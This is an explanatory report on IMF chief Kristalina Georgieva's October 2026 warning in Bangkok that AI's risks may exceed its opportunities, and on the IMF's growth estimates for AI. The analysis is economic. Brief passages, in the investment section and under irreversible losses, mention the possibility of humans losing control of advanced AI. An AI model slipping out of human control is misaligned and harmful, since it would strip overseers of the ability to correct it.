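# The IMF chief's October 2026 warning that AI's risks may exceed its opportunities

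## The IMF, its 2026 meetings in Bangkok and the AI boom

On 16 October 2026, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok, IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva said that without safeguards the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) may exceed the opportunities. According to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026), she also doubted that society yet has the ethical foundation it needs for the technology.

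The IMF works on the world economy and does not build or regulate AI. But by the autumn of 2026, spending on AI was affecting that economy about as much as a war was.

### What the IMF can and cannot do

Forty-four countries founded the IMF in 1944, in the aftermath of the Great Depression, and it now has 191 member countries. Each pays a subscription, called a quota, roughly based on its place in the world economy. These payments supply most of the IMF's resources.

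The IMF says it monitors economies, advises governments, trains officials, and lends to members in financial difficulty (up to about $1 trillion in total). *Road to Bangkok 2026* (2026), Nation Thailand's guide for readers in the host country, compares it to a family doctor who gives every member a yearly check-up and also runs an emergency room.

The IMF has no direct power over AI companies, so it cannot license a model, order a safety test or fine a developer. It also cannot make a bank hold more capital against its loans to a builder of data centers, though it can tell a finance ministry that the country's banks have lent too much to one industry. Governments and their regulators hold those powers. The day before the panel, Georgieva's *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) offered members advice, training and, if necessary, money "within our core macroeconomic mandate", which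 means growth, prices, public finances and the stability of the financial system. The IMF has the most leverage over governments that need to borrow from it, but the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are, do not need its loans.

The managing director's words carry very little formal weight. All the IMF's powers lie with its Board of Governors, on which each country has one governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. An Executive Board of 25 oversees the daily work. Georgieva chairs that board and heads the staff of about 3,100, but a remark she makes on a panel does not commit any member government. Even the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the twice-yearly survey that contains its forecasts, carries a notice at the front that its views are those of the staff and not necessarily those of the executive directors or their governments,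 although the directors had discussed the text on 28 September.

Informally, her words matter much more. Her staff write the assessments that finance ministries receive, and many of the people who hear her at these meetings run treasuries and central banks. If she calls something a risk, IMF economists will probably examine it more closely and some regulators will ask their banks about it. She has more authority on investment, debt and employment, where she can draw on the IMF's research, than on whether society has the right ethical foundation, where she speaks as a well-placed observer without that backing.

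### The annual meetings and the IMFC

The World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, finances development in poorer countries. The two hold their annual meetings in Washington for two years running and in another member country every third year, a custom that the IMF's *Thailand-2026* (2026) says reflects its global membership. The 2026 meetings ran from 12 to 18 October in Bangkok, which had last hosted them in 1991. Thai Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul reminded the delegates that in 1991 "the fax machine represented speed", according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). The Thai government said more than 19,000 people registered, Xinhua's *Thailand pitches "trusted connector" role* (2026) reports.

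The week combines formal business with a large program of seminars. The Board of Governors meets in plenary session, and Georgieva gave it her annual address on the same Friday as the AI panel. At the seminars, ministers and central bankers sit with company executives, academics and campaigners. Georgieva gave her warning at one of these, a session on AI and the world economy. The other speakers included Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, and Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at the AI developer Anthropic (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). Nobody negotiates or votes at these sessions. Thai officials published a digest of the week's themes, the "Bangkok Dialogue Notes", and stated that it was neither a negotiated outcome nor a set of formal recommendations.

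The closest thing to a collective position comes from the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the ministers and central bank governors who guide the IMF. It has 25 members, according to an IMF media release (2026). The Board of Governors created it by resolution from an older "Interim Committee", and the IMF's text of that resolution gives it an advisory role. It meets twice a year, at the spring and annual meetings. According to the IMF, the committee takes no formal votes, generally works by consensus, and closes each meeting with a communiqué to guide the staff's work for the next six months.

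Consensus among IMF members has become hard to reach. In April 2026 they failed to agree on a joint statement for the eighth time, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank from outside. The chair, Saudi Finance Minister Mohammed Al Jadaan, issued his own statement, which echoed much of what IMF management had been saying that week. A chair's statement also followed the Bangkok meeting. In *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*, Lawder (2026) reported on 17 October that the statement credited "advanced intelligence technologies", its term for AI, with a boost to investment and trade and added that they carried risks. This is milder than Georgieva's warning that the risks may outweigh the benefits.

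### The world economy that week

On 13 October, three days before the panel, the IMF published its new forecasts. World output, adjusted for inflation, had grown by 3.5% in 2025, and the staff expected it to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027.

The IMF's forecast for global growth in 2026 was 3.1% in October 2025, as Georgieva told the governors in her address, and 3.1% again in April 2026. It slipped to 3.0% in July and then returned to 3.1%. The forecast barely changed even though a war in the Middle East had closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that oil still cost more than $100 a barrel in October. Meanwhile, companies were investing heavily in data centers and chips. Georgieva called the war and this investment "two big opposing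 forces".

Economists would call the war a supply shock, meaning a sudden change in what an economy can produce. They would call the AI spending a demand shock, meaning a sudden change in how much people, firms and governments spend. A fall in supply raises prices and lowers output, while a jump in demand tends to raise both.

The closed strait fits the first pattern. Factories, freight and farming all depend on oil or products made with it, so when less oil arrives, firms produce less and at a higher cost, while households that pay more for fuel have less to spend on everything else. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF assumes an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel in 2026, about 41% more than in 2025. The IMF forecasts world inflation of 4.7%, up from 4.1%.

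The IMF estimates that the closure alone would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points. The loss was smaller, about 0.3 points, because Gulf producers found other routes for some of their oil, producers elsewhere pumped more, buyers drew on their stocks, and the world economy needs less oil per unit of output than it used to.

AI spending has the opposite effect. When a company orders a data center, builders, chip makers and suppliers of power equipment get more work straight away, before the data center is in use. National accounts record the spending as output whether or not the data center ever earns back its cost. There are also signs of this spending in prices. Hou (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, an account of the forecasts in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, notes that goods prices in some advanced economies had begun to reflect a rapid rise in the cost of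 memory chips.

A demand shock of this kind adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. Suppose that AI investment in some country equals 1% of its output in the first year and 2% in the second. The extra spending adds roughly one percentage point to growth in the second year. If investment then stays at 2%, it adds almost nothing to growth in the third year, and if it drops back to 1%, it lowers growth by about a point. (The effects are less exact in practice, because much of the money goes on imported equipment, which counts as another country's output.) The IMF assumes in its forecast that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

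AI could also bring about a supply shock, this time a welcome one. If firms learn to produce more in the same working hours, the economy's capacity grows and the pressure on prices eases. Unlike the lift from construction, that gain does not depend on investment rising every year. In her blog post, Georgieva writes that the demand shock is lifting growth now, while the supply shock is the "real promise", for which businesses, employees and consumers must first adapt. The IMF's staff were at least as cautious, writing, according to Hou's summary, that it remained to be seen whether the demand shock would turn into a supply shock. But in Xinhua's account of the plenary session in Bangkok, some policymakers credited AI with productivity momentum already under way in selected advanced economies.

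AI investment helped offset the energy shock in 2026, as much of the week's press coverage reported, but it was not the only support for growth. Lawder attributes the small improvement in the outlook largely to spending on AI infrastructure. By the IMF's figures, however, the adjustment in oil supply and use had already removed two thirds of the damage, which left much less for AI investment to offset. The World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient — so far* credits AI investment along with quick changes in energy markets, government support, and better economic policy in many developing countries.

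The forecast could easily go wrong. It assumes that the strait reopens in March 2027 and that conditions are broadly back to normal by October 2027, while the oil stocks that cushioned the first months of the war are running down. Forecast growth also varies very widely between countries. In the *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), IMF staff judged the risks more balanced than in April. By October they thought growth was more likely to fall short of the forecast than to beat it, partly because investors might lose faith in AI's profits.

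### Who is spending, and on what

Much of the investment comes from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centers and rent out computing power. Some of their biggest customers are companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation to train and a good deal more to run once people are using it, so its developer needs more data centers than most could build alone.

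Georgieva expects total investment in AI to exceed what earlier generations put into the railroads, the electricity grid or the internet. She also points out that hyperscalers invest in the same developers that buy computing capacity from them, a loop that matters a great deal for the financial risks. Spending on buildings, chips and power lines is enough to raise the growth figures. Whether it also raises productivity depends on what the models can do and how widely firms adopt them.

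By October 2026 AI models could work as agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Georgieva lists building these agents among the new kinds of job that AI has created. In computer security, she writes, AI speeds up both the discovery of software flaws and the attacks that exploit them, so attackers and defenders now work at machine speed. In September Anthropic had proposed that the leading AI companies work out a coordinated way to pause the development of advanced systems, because the technology was improving so fast that people might lose control of it. On the panel in Bangkok, Clark referred to what he works on as superintelligence.

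## What Georgieva said, and what her warning claims

No IMF recording or transcript of Friday's panel with Clark and Macklem appears to be public. Georgieva's remarks are known from a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne and an Associated Press (AP) report by Kurtenbach. The reports overlap mainly in her comments about racing cars, so the order of her remarks is uncertain.

### The panel on 16 October

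Georgieva made headlines by saying, according to Reuters, "If there are no safeguards, then the risks may exceed the opportunities." She added that "above all, we do need an ethical foundation", and then said, "I'm not sure we are there as a society". In the same session she said that AI was already strengthening the world economy, but could also cause negative shocks if large productivity gains took longer to arrive than people hoped.

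AP quotes more of the racing comparison. "We are racing, and the question is how do we put barriers?" Georgieva said, so that a car flying off the track would not kill anyone. Barriers at a Formula One circuit protect spectators but don't slow the race or make a crash less likely, so her comparison supports limiting the harm from AI while development continues at speed. Clark replied that the cars might not have brakes either, which is a different and larger worry. Her comparison is also slightly generous to the industry, because most of the people AI could hurt, unlike spectators at a race, never chose to be near the danger.

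She was friendly to the developers in the room, saying "I have high respect for the industry" and calling its work "incredibly important for humanity". She said the industry might give the world "the biggest gift", but that the gift would lose much of its worth if people died under the wheels. She thought some self-regulation was appropriate. She also asked Clark whether Anthropic could work on the manners of AI agents, which she finds "really annoying".

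Macklem expected AI to bring a benefit "in aggregate", with winners and losers, and compared it to the opening of trade. Central Banking's *Georgieva* (2026) contrasts her ambivalence with his cautious optimism and Clark's bullishness. Ambivalence seems the right word for her, and she showed it all week.

### What else she said that week

Georgieva had already discussed AI in a speech in Singapore on 7 October, ahead of the meetings. "Love it, hate it or fear it, AI is here," she said, according to Fortune's *IMF chief slams' cowardice to make 'tough political choices' on AI* (2026). She described it as a key driver of countries' relative fortunes and criticised governments for putting off hard decisions on debt and inflation as well as AI. The word "cowardice" comes from the headline and does not appear in her quoted remarks.

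On Monday 12 October, at her first appearance in Bangkok, Georgieva spoke about jobs, calling AI "a slow-moving tsunami" but a "tsunami nonetheless". The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) adds that she saw it shifting the economy toward capital and away from labor. Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*, quotes her doubting that any young person wants a career as a barista, an example she used again on Friday. Bangkokbiznews' *World bank-IMF ชู ‘จ้างงาน’ วาระโลก หนุนพลัง AI พลิกโฉมเศรษฐกิจโลก* (2026), a Thai account of the day, reports that she also credited the rush to adapt to AI with helping to keep world growth at about 3% despite the energy crisis.

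The blog post of 15 October is the fullest statement of Georgieva's position, and the only one from that week that is entirely an argument about AI. It opens with the investment boom and the productivity gains that might follow, then covers how a boom financed this way could end badly and how AI may affect work. She then gives policymakers three principles: safeguard economic and financial stability, enable adoption and innovation, and support workers. She ranks stability highest ("The priority should be to preserve stability").

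Georgieva asks for more digital infrastructure, power supply and private risk capital, and easier entry for new firms, under a principle about adoption that is easy to miss in the coverage. Her title, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, therefore covers two mistakes a country can make: letting the risks build up, and failing to adopt the technology and falling behind. Somebody who read only Friday's sentence would probably overlook the second.

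In her address to the governors on Friday, she said that "our boat is being lashed by the waves of technology and geopolitics", Xinhua reported. On Saturday 17 October, as the meetings wound down, she summed them up as a week of "both optimism and worry". She counted "the promise of AI" among the reasons for optimism, but also listed AI first among her worries, ahead of inflation, debt, wars and climate risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IMF chief says has 'optimism' and 'worry' after Bangkok annual meetings*.

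### What the sentence commits her to

Georgieva's sentence on Friday was a conditional about a world without safeguards, and she made no claim about a world with them. Listeners tend to infer that safeguards would be enough, because in ordinary talk "if" often means "only if". For example, a child told "no ice cream if you don't finish your dinner" will expect ice cream after finishing. But the inference doesn't follow, just as a patient who may die without an operation may also die with it. Georgieva could believe her own warning and still think that the best available safeguards would fall short.

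Taken literally, her condition was not met in October 2026, because some safeguards already existed. Clark mentioned two on the panel: early rules in the European Union and voluntary commitments by companies in the United States. Georgieva almost certainly meant "no adequate safeguards", the phrase Reuters used to open its report, since she went on to ask how anyone could build guardrails for a technology that changes so fast. Read that way, the warning does apply to the real world, but it depends on how much protection counts as adequate, which she did not specify.

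The word "may" leaves Georgieva's warning open to two readings. The weaker is that in some possible futures, AI without safeguards does more harm than good, which hardly anyone would dispute. The stronger is that the harms of AI without safeguards could outweigh the benefits once each possible outcome is weighted by its likelihood. She did not give a probability for either or make a forecast.

Georgieva said that AI was already supporting growth, and she judged its net effect on jobs to be positive, though with poor pay in many of the new ones. She did not say that the risks exceed the opportunities now.

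Most headlines kept the "may" or the "could", and several kept the condition, so their changes to her wording are easy to overlook. For example, The News International's *IMF chief warns AI risks could outweigh benefits without proper safeguards* (2026) replaces her word "opportunities" with "benefits". An opportunity is a chance of a gain, while a benefit is the gain itself. The risks would have to be larger to outweigh actual gains than to outweigh a chance of them, so the headline makes a stronger claim than she did. The line beneath it has her urging "strict regulatory guardrails", which is hard to reconcile with her support for self-regulation.

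Finance.ua's headline, *Світ недооцінює небезпеки від штучного інтелекту* ("The world underestimates the dangers of artificial intelligence"), goes further and attributes the claim to the IMF. Neither Reuters nor AP quotes Georgieva on how well the world judges those dangers, and her remarks on a panel are not an IMF finding.

### What it takes for risks to exceed opportunities

Weighing a risk against an opportunity requires knowing at least the size of the possible gain, the size of the possible loss, and the chance of the loss. The following numbers are invented and only show how these three combine.

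Suppose that AI without safeguards brings either a gain of 5 or a loss of 10, in whatever units, and call the chance of the loss p. The expected value, meaning the average of the outcomes weighted by their chances, is

5 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 5 − 15p.

The expected value is zero when p is one in three. If the loss is more likely than that, the risks exceed the opportunities. If safeguards halve the loss from 10 to 5, the expected value becomes 5 − 10p, and the break-even point rises to one in two. Somebody who puts the chance of the loss at 40% should therefore accept the bet only with the safeguards, which raise its average value from −1 to +1.

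Safeguards that make the loss less likely, like brakes in the racing comparison, can help even more than those that make it smaller, like barriers. If they cut the chance of a loss from 40% to 20% and leave its size at 10, the bet is worth +2, because avoiding the loss also means getting the gain.

Safeguards usually have drawbacks, too. Suppose the ones that halve the loss also slow adoption, reducing the gain from 5 to 4. The expected value is then 4 − 9p with safeguards and 5 − 15p without them, so they are worth having only if p is greater than one in six. Two officials who agree on every other number could still disagree about safeguards if one puts the chance of the loss at 10% and the other at 30%.

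All this assumes that the world gets either the gain or the loss, never both. That fits one of the dangers Georgieva described on the panel, that productivity gains won't arrive on time after companies have spent so heavily, but it fits job losses poorly because those would come with AI's success. The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik told Reuters the week before that many workers could lose their jobs if the gains arrive, and that the investment in data centers could end in a costly financial correction if they don't. If the gain of 5 is certain and a loss of 10 may come on top of it with probability p, the expected value is 5 − 10p and the break-even probability is already one in two. If the loss is 5 instead, it cancels the gain only when it is certain.

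The same gain and loss can therefore lead to different conclusions depending on how they are connected. In her post, Georgieva put the IMF's estimate of the gain at around half a percentage point of growth a year. On the panel, as reported, she gave no figure for the size or likelihood of the losses. Without those figures, nobody can check whether the risks would exceed the opportunities, so her statement is best taken as a judgment by someone who sees a lot of evidence.

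### Losses that nobody can undo, or that fall on other people

Expected value is a better guide to bets that can be repeated than to those where a single loss rules out any more. For example, a technology might raise incomes every year but carry a 1% annual chance of a disaster from which there is no recovery (these numbers are again invented). Any one year may look like a good bet, but the chance of a disaster over fifty years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. One can still use expected value by counting everything the disaster would wipe out in later years, but the answer then depends almost entirely on the value one assigns to those losses.

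Most of the harm AI might do in Georgieva's own field would be reversible. Stock markets recover, if slowly, and a bank shut down by a cyberattack can usually reopen. People recover less reliably, as do countries that miss a technology while others build on it. The clearest case of an irreversible loss is the one Anthropic raised in September, that humans might lose control of advanced AI. The IMF has no special expertise on that risk. Georgieva ends her post by calling on the world to "embrace the challenge together, and learn as we go", which is sensible advice when people will still be able to learn from their mistakes.

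Delay can also cause irreversible harm. South Asian Herald's *IMF chief Kristalina Georgieva says AI could boost global GDP* reports that, at a summit in India in February 2026, Georgieva spoke of a woman in Nagaland, in the country's remote northeast, who could get a medical diagnosis from a picture on a smartphone. If a safeguard delayed such a tool for five years, some patients would not live to use it. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to choose safeguards carefully and to give the worst outcomes more weight than an average would give them, but it doesn't settle every case in favor of caution.

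The other difficulty is that a total can hide who loses. If 90 people gain 1 each and 10 people lose 5 each, the group as a whole is ahead by 40. Economists often reply that the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. That is true here, since the winners gain 90 and the losers lose 50, but the losers remain worse off unless someone actually compensates them.

Macklem was making this point when he compared AI with trade. Open trade created great wealth and lifted millions out of poverty, he said, but many millions of others lost their livelihoods, and "without a system to help them cope with the loss you get a backlash". Georgieva had drawn the same lesson in June 2026 on a Bloomberg podcast, which Taipei Times' *World is not ready for shocks that are piling up* (2026) covered. She included the IMF among those who had failed to see the backlash coming. The world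 economy did better as a whole, she said, but "many communities were hollowed out because their jobs disappeared" (quoted in The Vibes' *IMF chief warns world must adapt to era of constant crises*). She did not want the same to happen with AI.

By her account, globalization passes an expected-value test, yet she still counts it as a failure that nobody should repeat. It would be strange if she judged AI only by whether its total benefits exceed its total harms. Her line about the gift also suggests that she doesn't, because she treats the gift as less worthwhile once the car has run over people, without asking whether the rest of the crowd gained enough to make up for it. By "exceed", she probably means something closer to "make unacceptable" than to "add up to more than".

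This matters most between countries. A government can choose to tax those who gain from AI and support those who lose, but no treasury does this for the world. The IMF can lend to countries that fall behind, but they have to repay the loans, and many of the poorest countries already struggle with their debts.

### Her public line since January 2024

Georgieva's most repeated figure, that AI affects roughly 40% of jobs worldwide, comes from a January 2024 IMF staff note on generative AI and the future of work. She used it again in the October 2026 post. She has used the image of a tsunami since at least May 2024, when she applied it to the labor market at an event in Zurich, according to Reuters.

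By the autumn of 2025, her warnings also covered finance. In her 8 October speech, *Opportunity in a Time of Change* (IMF, 2025), she warned that stock valuations were approaching the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier and that a sharp correction could drag down world growth. At the annual meetings the following week, she told reporters that "AI will contribute to growth", according to CCTV+'s *USA-IMF/World Economy/AI* (2025).

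She raised ethics that same week, a year before Bangkok. *IMF's Georgieva says countries lack regulatory, ethical foundation for AI* (Shalal, 2025) reports her telling civil society groups on 13 October that "where the world is falling shortest is on regulation and ethics". She was drawing on the AI Preparedness Index, the IMF's score of how ready countries are to adopt AI, which includes regulation and ethics among its four areas. She also urged the groups to "ring the alarm bells" with the message "that staying still is falling behind". Her alarm there was about poor countries getting too little AI, rather than about the lack of ethics.

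In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, she said again that a tsunami was hitting the labor market and worried that opportunities were "much more present in some places than in others", according to TradeArabia's *AI ‘tsunami’ about to hit jobs, warns IMF chief*. She was at her most hopeful a month later at the Indian summit, where she spoke of "countless small wins" and gave a higher estimate of the boost to growth than in her October post. In a March interview, Business Today's *Labour market faces an AI tsunami* (2026), she named the gap between haves and have-nots as the biggest risk. In April she also warned that the global monetary system was not ready for cyberattacks, according to AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026). On 25 August she told reporters that there were "significant unknowns" about AI's future impact, including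 possible risks to financial stability, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026).

Much of what she said in Bangkok was familiar. She had first used the tsunami metaphor more than two years earlier, and had since begun calling it slow-moving. She had also expressed her doubt about ethics a year earlier, in stronger terms. In 2025 she said the ethical foundation was "still to come into place", while in 2026 she was "not sure" that society was there.

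The comparison itself does seem to be new. In her earlier reported remarks, Georgieva described both gains and dangers and asked governments to pursue the gains and manage the dangers. In October 2026 she said that the dangers could outweigh the gains, and that the outcome depended on safeguards. Her treatment of ethics had changed too. In 2025 ethics was one of four areas in a measure of readiness, and a country that scored badly on it risked missing out on AI. In Bangkok she said that society needed an ethical foundation "above all".

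## The opportunities: how much growth AI could bring, and to which countries

In 2026 Georgieva gave two different estimates of how much AI could add to global growth, but she did not quantify the harm it might do. At the Indian summit in February, she said AI could raise annual global growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points, South Asian Herald reported. In her October post, she wrote that the boost could be "on the order of half a percentage point" a year over the next decade.

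Both figures matter more than they seem to, because growth compounds. A world economy of 100 that grew by 3% a year without AI would reach about 134 after ten years. An extra half point of growth each year would bring it to 141 (about 5% more), and an extra 0.8 points would bring it to 145 (about 8% more). Output would stay that much higher even if growth then fell back to 3%.

### Where the two figures come from

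The February figure is the top of a range. The IMF's January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) said that AI might add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term, depending on how quickly firms adopt it and how much countries improve their readiness for it. At 0.1 points a year, the world would be only about 1% richer after a decade than it would be without AI.

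Georgieva left out the lower end of the estimate when she spoke on a panel the day after her speech. She said "we say 0.8%" and added that the world would then grow faster than it had before the pandemic, according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

Half a point is close to the middle of the January range, so the most likely explanation for the change is that she quoted the best case in February and something like a central estimate in October. But her post cites no study for the half point, so IMF staff may also have become less optimistic. Three days before the post appeared, she said AI could add 0.5 to 1 point to Asia's growth and 0.2 to 0.8 points to growth in its emerging economies, according to TMTPost's Chinese news item *IMF总裁格奥尔基耶娃：人工智能可使亚洲经济增长率提高0.5至1个百分点*.

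### From tasks to growth, step by step

The published IMF research closest to these figures is *The Global Impact of AI*, an April 2025 working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues. It estimated how AI would affect output in each part of the world over ten years. Neither of Georgieva's figures comes directly from the paper, which, like all IMF working papers, presents its authors' views and not the institution's.

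Cerutti and colleagues start their calculation from existing scores of each occupation's exposure, meaning how far its tasks overlap with what AI can do. They count a job as highly exposed if it scores above the median, then calculate the share of each industry's workers in such jobs. In services and construction, the share is 67% in the United States and 47% in low-income countries. It is much lower everywhere in farming, mining and manufacturing.

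Next they need the gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. They start from earlier IMF simulations for the United Kingdom, in which AI raises productivity by 1.3% to 3.4% over ten years. Those simulations assume that AI takes over work fast enough for labor's share of national income to fall as quickly as it did during earlier automation, and that savings on labor costs are similar to those in other studies. They do not count adoption task by task.

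To get from one country to the rest, the economists scale the gain:

gain in a country = benchmark gain × (its preparedness × its exposure) ÷ (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × its access to AI

Preparedness is a country's score on the AI Preparedness Index. Access is 1 for a country that can freely obtain chips, data and computing power, and lower for one that cannot. For the United States, the formula gives a productivity gain of 1.5% in a low scenario and 4.3% in a high one. For services in a low-income country with a preparedness score of 0.35, compared with America's 0.77, the gain is about a third of the American gain. The ratio is calculated as (0.35 × 0.47) ÷ (0.77 × 0.67).

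Finally, the economists feed these gains into the IMF's large model of the world economy. In the model, firms that become more productive also invest more, so output rises more than productivity. In the low scenario, world productivity rises by 0.8% and world output by 1.3%, compared with 2.4% and nearly 4% in the high scenario.

Spread over ten years, that is between 0.1 and 0.4 points of growth a year. The bottom is almost the same as in the January range, but the top is only half as high. Georgieva's half point is lower than her February figure but still above the paper's high scenario. In that scenario, growth runs about half a point faster for the first five years, but the boost then fades to about 0.3 points, whereas she expects half a point for the whole decade.

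That doesn't make it wrong. The paper dates from early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Its model also leaves out unemployment and the trouble firms have reorganizing around a new technology, both of which could lower growth. But it measures exposure to AI through people's jobs, so it may miss gains from using AI in robots and machines, which matter most for a manufacturing country like China.

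### Why economists differ by a factor of ten

Cerutti and colleagues chose two scenarios because outside economists disagree widely. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology multiplied together a few assumptions and estimated that AI would raise American productivity by only about 0.7% in ten years. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework in 2024 and estimated 6.8%.

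| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed work where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Labor cost saved on that work | 27% | 40% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | about 0.7% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the first three rows gives 1.2% and 12%, which are too high because the savings apply only to labor. If labor makes up about 57% of costs, multiplying by that share gives the correct totals.

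Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will do. Acemoglu puts the share at 4.6% of all work (20% × 23%), while Aghion and Bunel put it at 30%, six and a half times as much. Their figures for the savings on each task differ only by a factor of one and a half. Which estimate is more believable therefore depends less on how much faster a programmer works with AI than on how many jobs will use it for a substantial part of the work.

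Acemoglu's number on that question is now out of date. He counted a task as exposed only if AI models from about 2023 could affect more than half of the activities in it. Agents have arrived since then, so much of what he excluded now belongs in the first row of the table. The second row is harder to update, because firms may not yet find it worthwhile to hand over a task that a model can do. Somebody may have to check the result, the data may be disorganized, or the law may require a human signature. Acemoglu's 23% may also be far too low, but we can't conclude that from better models alone.

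Scaling up the high scenario of Cerutti and colleagues gives a rough idea of what Georgieva's figures require. For world output to be 5% higher after ten years, American productivity has to rise by 5% to 6%, a little less than Aghion and Bunel's central estimate. For world output to be 8% higher, American productivity has to rise by 8% to 9%, which is above their central estimate but well inside their range of 0.7% to 12.4%. Half a point is thus fairly optimistic by the standards of this literature, and 0.8 of a point very optimistic, though neither is extreme.

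Information technology added about 0.47 points a year to American productivity growth between 1995 and 2006, according to research by Dale Jorgenson and colleagues that the IMF economists cite. Georgieva's half point would be a gain of similar size for the entire world, including countries where few people work at a computer. Her figure is for output, though, which is slightly easier to raise than productivity.

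All these estimates cover only the gains from doing existing work more cheaply. They leave out most of what might follow if AI sped up scientific discovery, which Aghion and Bunel also discuss, and they don't account for the superintelligence that Clark described on the panel. If Clark is right, half a point is probably much too low. Anyone who weighs the IMF's estimated gain against the risk of people losing control of AI is therefore comparing a mild version of the technology with an extreme one.

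### Whether the gain is visible yet

In the IMF's last clear verdict, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then its chief economist, said AI had not yet produced measurable gains in global productivity, according to *AI Boom's Productivity Paradox*, an article on the Indian news site New Kerala. He thought it could raise productivity growth significantly later. Georgieva likewise puts the gain in the future in her October post, although some of the policymakers in Bangkok thought productivity in a few advanced economies was already benefiting.

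Official growth figures can't show how much AI contributes, because half a point of growth is small compared with the other things that move an economy in a year. In January 2026 the IMF expected the world to grow by 3.3% that year and thought rapid adoption of AI might add up to 0.3 points. Then the war began, and by October the forecast was 3.1%.

The investment boom makes AI's effect on productivity even harder to measure. IMF staff estimate that spending on technology added about 0.3 percentage points to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025. The new equipment also raises output per hour, even if AI has not yet made workers better at their jobs. Total factor productivity is meant to exclude the effect of extra equipment, but statisticians calculate it as the growth left over after accounting for labor and capital, so it includes any errors in measuring either.

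New technologies can also lower productivity before they raise it. Firms that switched from steam power to electricity had to rearrange their factories around the new motors, and productivity growth slowed while they learned. Cerutti and colleagues note that their simulations don't include this kind of dip.

A boost that began in 2025 and built up gradually would be hard to detect by late 2026, so the lack of a visible gain is only weak evidence against the half-point estimate. But the estimate still rests on assumptions about adoption rather than any observed change in the world's productivity. According to AsiaOne, Rodrik said we don't know whether the productivity benefits will materialize.

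### The countries that gain from building AI

So far, the money from AI has gone mainly to countries that build data centers or supply them. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand (imports minus exports) for chips and other AI equipment, Kurtenbach reports from the IMF's October forecasts. Much of the equipment comes from a few economies in East and Southeast Asia, and Georgieva said in Bangkok that many of them were benefiting greatly (Shalal and Wee, 2026, *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits*).

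Trade in the semiconductors, servers and other goods needed for AI infrastructure grew by 67% in the first half of 2026 and made up almost half of the growth in world goods trade, according to World Trade Organization estimates in Pan (2026), *全球经济复苏悄然“踩刹车”，AI撑起半壁贸易增量*, an article in Yicai. The organization expected Asia's goods exports to rise by nearly 10% over the year while Europe's stagnated. It expected African exports to grow by almost 6%, so a region can export more without much involvement in AI hardware.

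Growth as a whole has become concentrated too. By the IMF's count, 32 economies accounted for 95% of world growth in October, compared with 54 in April. The war, rather than AI, explains a large part of this change. The count is based on growth, not output, so countries drop off the list when their growth collapses, whatever AI is doing elsewhere. Xinhua reports that the IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3% in 2026, and those of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 10%.

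Energy costs and AI demand do affect some countries together. The IMF's strongest performers need little imported energy and are deeply involved in making AI hardware. The weakest include many low-income countries that import their fuel and sell nothing to data centers. They face higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes, with no AI boom to offset them.

### The countries that gain from using it

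A country that makes no chips could still benefit once its firms, clinics and schools use AI, and in the long run such use should matter more than the construction boom. Cerutti and colleagues expect these gains to be uneven as well. In their high scenario, output after ten years is 5.4% higher in the United States, 4.4% higher in the European Union and Switzerland, 3.5% higher in China and 2.7% higher in low-income countries. Georgieva said in India that countries that move fast on skills, digital infrastructure and adoption could do twice as well as those that don't.

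Poor countries gain less partly because fewer of their people do work that AI can help with. Somebody who plants rice by hand or carries bricks has few tasks that a language model could take over. This also protects those workers from disruption.

The difference is larger in money than in percentages. For illustration, if output per person is $50,000 in a rich country and $1,000 in a poor one, a gain of 5.4% is worth $2,700 per person in the rich country, and a gain of 2.7% is worth $27 in the poor one. Both countries are better off, but the gap in output per person has widened.

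These estimates all assume that every country can buy the technology. Cerutti and colleagues also ran a scenario in which export restrictions and shortages halve the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. Output in those countries is then about 1 percentage point lower than it would have been, and the American gain is more than three times that of the low-income group. The better-prepared emerging economies lose more than the poorest countries because they would have made more use of the technology.

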